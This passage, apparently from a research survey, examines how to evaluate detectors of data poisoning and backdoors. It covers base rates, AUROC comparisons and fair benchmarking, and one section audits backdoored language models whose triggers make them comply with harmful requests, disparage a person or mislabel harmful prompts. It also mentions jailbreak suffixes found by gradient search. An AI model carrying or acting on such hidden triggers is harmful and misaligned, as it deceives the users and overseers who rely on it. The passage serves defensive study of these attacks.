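Another possible reason is that BARBIE had fewer clean models to learn from. Zhang and colleagues used 60 clean models per dataset to set the normal ranges, all with the same architecture. Yu and colleagues had 150 clean models for 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, or seven or eight per combination. If a defender measures one quantity in k clean models, the chance that a new clean model falls outside their range is 2/(k + 1). That is about 3% for 60 models but 25% for seven. BARBIE widens its ranges to reduce this problem, but it also checks many quantities, each of which can cause a false alarm.

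### When correct verdicts differ

In this table, the sticker is the pattern that the attacker intended as the trigger.

| Situation | Input | Training set poisoned? | Input carries a trigger? | Model backdoored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned a backdoor from poisoned data | Stickered stop sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model learned a backdoor from poisoned data | Ordinary stop sign | Yes | No | Yes |
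| The data was poisoned, but the model did not learn the backdoor | Stickered stop sign | Yes | No | No |
| Someone wrote a backdoor into the weights after clean training | Stickered stop sign | No | Yes | Yes |

If the model didn't learn the backdoor, the sticker is not a trigger. Some models barely learn a backdoor even when they are trained on poisoned data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on poisoned data to make them write strongly negative replies when a trigger was present. Even the most successful version worked on only 5% of triggered prompts for OLMo-3-7B and 8% for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 71% to 85% for four other models. A search of the training data should still report the poison, because a different model trained on the same data might learn the backdoor.

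Researchers must therefore decide what counts as a correct answer before they score a detector. If they label every model trained on poisoned data as backdoored, a model-level detector is marked wrong when it correctly passes a model that did not learn the backdoor. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by leaving out weak attacks. The main comparison in *SCR*, for example, includes only attacks that succeed on more than 80% of triggered inputs. This is sensible for comparing detectors of the same kind, but it removes many of the cases in which dataset-level and model-level results should differ.

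### Auditing language models without their training data

*ToxScreen* is a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make models comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write negative replies or disparage a particular person. The imagined defender can read the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger and has no training data or clean version of the model.

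The most successful method was a simple look-up, in which Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 candidate strings, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. They also tried methods that use the model's gradients to optimise a suffix, but these never recovered the trigger and instead found jailbreaks that would work without a backdoor.

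Hughes and colleagues made the look-up easier by including the planted trigger among the candidates and inserting every candidate at the position used in training. The test therefore shows how often a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. The look-up also requires about 3.6 million replies from each model, and testing every pair of the 24,000 strings would require trying 576 million candidates.

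A high success rate doesn't prove that a string is the trigger. In one version of Qwen3-4B that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random candidates also made harmful prompts come out as "safe". For a backdoor meant to make the same model comply with harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th. Phrases related to the trigger can also activate a backdoor. A Llama model with "Joe Biden" as its trigger also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

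To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how a small change to the input alters the link between the weights and the behaviour. Let B measure how strongly the model's refusal mechanism is active, θ be the weights and x the input. They compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and take its largest singular value, σ₁. A trigger should bypass the refusal mechanism and reduce σ₁. They therefore divide σ₁ with the candidate string by σ₁ without it, and keep candidates that have a ratio of 0.80 or less and a success rate of at least 30%. This removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the result needs confirming with a threshold fixed in advance.

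A defender may not need to find the exact trigger. If thousands of random strings make a model comply with harmful requests, that is reason enough not to release it, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Access to the training data can still help a lot. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), data monitoring flagged poisoned examples, but black-box audits of the resulting models mostly missed the planted behaviour.

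### How many flags are correct

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common poison or triggers are. If π is the share of examples that are poisoned, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

*SCR* reports a true positive rate of 98.2% and a false positive rate of 1.02% for its detector on a patch attack that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. At these rates, in a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned, the detector would flag about 491 poisoned images and 505 clean ones, and miss nine poisoned images. A flagged image would therefore be about as likely to be clean as poisoned. If only 50 images were poisoned and the rates stayed the same, the detector would flag about 49 poisoned images and 509 clean ones, so only 9% of the flags would be correct.

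The formula assumes that both rates stay the same when the amount of poison changes, which isn't always true. For example, SCR flagged nothing in unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data.

Triggered inputs may be much rarer at run time than poisoned examples are in a compromised training set. Suppose one input in a million carries a trigger and the detector has a false positive rate of 1%. Even a detector that catches every trigger would then raise about 10,000 false alarms for each one. At these rates, a car that checks 1,000 signs a day would have about ten false alarms daily and encounter a trigger roughly once every three years.

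For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million. Typical experiments are far too small to measure such a low rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The original STRIP experiments used 2,000 clean images per setting, so they could rule out only rates above about 0.15%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean inputs without a false alarm.

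The same calculation applies to models. Suppose a public repository has 100,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored. At the rates that Yu and colleagues report, HTell would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged models would be backdoored. This is still useful because the repository could run a slower detector on the about 2,200 flagged models instead of all 100,000.

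### Turning one verdict into another

To judge whether a dataset was poisoned, a defender who has flagged individual training examples needs to know how many flags a clean dataset normally produces. A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags about 500 images in a clean set of 50,000, so one flag is not enough evidence of poisoning.

If clean images were flagged independently, the number of flags would have a standard deviation of about 22. The defender could report poisoning when the count exceeds 567, three standard deviations above the expected 500. With 100 poisoned images, all of them flagged, the total would be about 599, and the defender would notice. With 50, it would be about 550, and the defender would usually miss the poisoning.

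Flags on real data are not independent. In Tamang's tests on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, activation clustering flagged no images with three networks but more than a thousand with each of the other two, so a cut-off of 567 would have produced two false alarms. The defender should therefore set the cut-off using several clean datasets, or at least several networks trained on clean data. Counting flags doesn't work for spectral signatures, because that method deletes the same share of every dataset.

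A model detector can also help filter inputs if it recovers a trigger. Wang and colleagues added the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered to clean images and found the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly. The filter flags incoming images that activate these neurons unusually strongly. In the traffic-sign model, the neurons' average activation was 43 on clean images, 270 on images with the recovered trigger and 304 on images with the attacker's original trigger.

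A filter based on activations can work even if the recovered trigger differs from the attacker's. In one face-recognition model, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered one had a mask total of 311 and appeared elsewhere in the image. A filter that compared pixels would probably have missed the original trigger. But the neurons selected with the recovered trigger had an average activation of 17.1 on images with the original trigger, compared with 2.1 on clean images. A defender who has the training data could run the same filter on it to look for poisoned examples.

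Methods that only determine whether a model is backdoored, such as BARBIE, do not identify poisoned training examples or triggered inputs. HTell and DFBScanner also identify the target class, which narrows the search, but most images in that class may be legitimate.

Scores designed to detect triggered inputs can also fail to identify backdoored models. To compare BARBIE with Beatrix, Zhang and colleagues used the threshold that Beatrix calculates for inputs as a score for the whole model, and flagged models whose thresholds were unusually low. This caught 98.6% of models with a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, but none on the other three datasets. Beatrix calculates its threshold from clean images, and a backdoor may not change it. The failure on traffic signs is therefore weak evidence against Beatrix as an input detector, since it detected triggered traffic-sign images well when Ma and colleagues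 tested it.

### Why AUROC figures from different levels are not comparable

An AUROC can compare a random poisoned example with a random clean one, or a random backdoored model with a random clean one. The same scores can give opposite results in the two cases.

Suppose a detector scores every clean input to a backdoored model 0.1 and every triggered input 0.3. Its AUROC over these inputs is 1. Now suppose it scores every input to a clean model 0.4, perhaps because that model is unusually confident. If we score each model by its highest-scoring input, the clean model gets 0.4 and the backdoored one 0.3, so the AUROC over these two models is 0. Conversely, HTell may rank every backdoored model above every clean one, but if we assign a backdoored model's score to each of its inputs, the inputs all tie and the AUROC over them is 0.5.

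The same AUROC can also have very different practical consequences. In a dataset of 500 poisoned and 49,500 clean images, an AUROC of 0.99 means that an average of 495 clean images rank as more suspicious than a given poisoned one. In a test with 20 clean models, an average of only 0.2 clean models rank as more suspicious than a given backdoored one.

A large number of scores can also make a result look more reliable than it is. A test on 50,000 images may use only one trained network, and the result could change with another random seed. A test on 50 models has far fewer scores but includes the variation between training runs.

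### Conditions for a fair comparison

Detectors should be compared on the same attacks at the same poisoning rates. In a set of patch attacks on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that HTell detected all 48 models trained with 10% of the data poisoned, but only 43 of 48 trained with 1% poisoned. SPECTRE's two very different results for Adaptive-Blend also show that test conditions can greatly affect the results of a single detector.

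A comparison should also give detectors the same access and prior knowledge, or at least state the differences. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds of six competing detectors using 30% of the backdoored models and 30% of the clean ones, while BARBIE used only the clean ones. This gave the competitors an advantage, since a real defender seldom has examples of the attack. In *SCR*, most detectors had clean images, while SPECTRE had none but knew the target class and the amount of poison. Before looking at scores, a defender should rule out methods that need data or knowledge they don't have.

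True positive rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, BARBIE detected 87.9% of backdoored models, while FeatureRE, which reconstructs triggers in feature space, detected 44.0%. But BARBIE also flagged 59.1% of clean models, compared with 11.6% for FeatureRE. The true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 29 percentage points for BARBIE and 32 for FeatureRE, so BARBIE was no better at separating backdoored from clean models.

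Detectors that classify different things need to be compared on the same outcomes, such as the attack success rate and clean accuracy after the defender has acted on the results. Matching their false positive rates is not enough, because wrongly flagging 1% of images has different consequences from wrongly flagging 1% of models.

Dataset-level detection can be evaluated by testing the model retrained on the filtered data. In *SCR*, the retrained CIFAR-10 models had an average attack success rate of 0.54% and a clean accuracy of 94.6%. A control that deleted the same number of images from each class at random had the same accuracy but an attack success rate of 93.6%, so the drop in attack success came from removing poisoned images and not just from having less data.

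In input-level detection, the defender rejects flagged inputs. Suppose a backdoored model has a clean accuracy of 94% and an attack success rate of 100%, and the filter has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The attack then succeeds on 5% of triggered inputs. If rejected clean inputs count as errors and the filter rejects correct and incorrect predictions equally often, clean accuracy falls to about 93.1%. Reporting attack success rate and clean accuracy, rather than only the filter's true positive rate, allows the results to be compared with those from retraining.

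The effect of a model-level detector on accuracy and security depends on what the defender does with a flagged model. Refusing to use it stops the attack but leaves the defender without a classifier. If the defender replaces or repairs it, the evaluation should include the accuracy and security of the resulting model.

The methods also differ in when they need computation. Cleaning a dataset normally requires at least one extra training run. HTell runs once per model and takes 13 milliseconds, whereas BARBIE took more than five hours on a model with 200 classes. STRIP takes little time per input, but it has to run for as long as the model is in use, and even with only ten blends it needs about 1.7 hours of computation for every million inputs.
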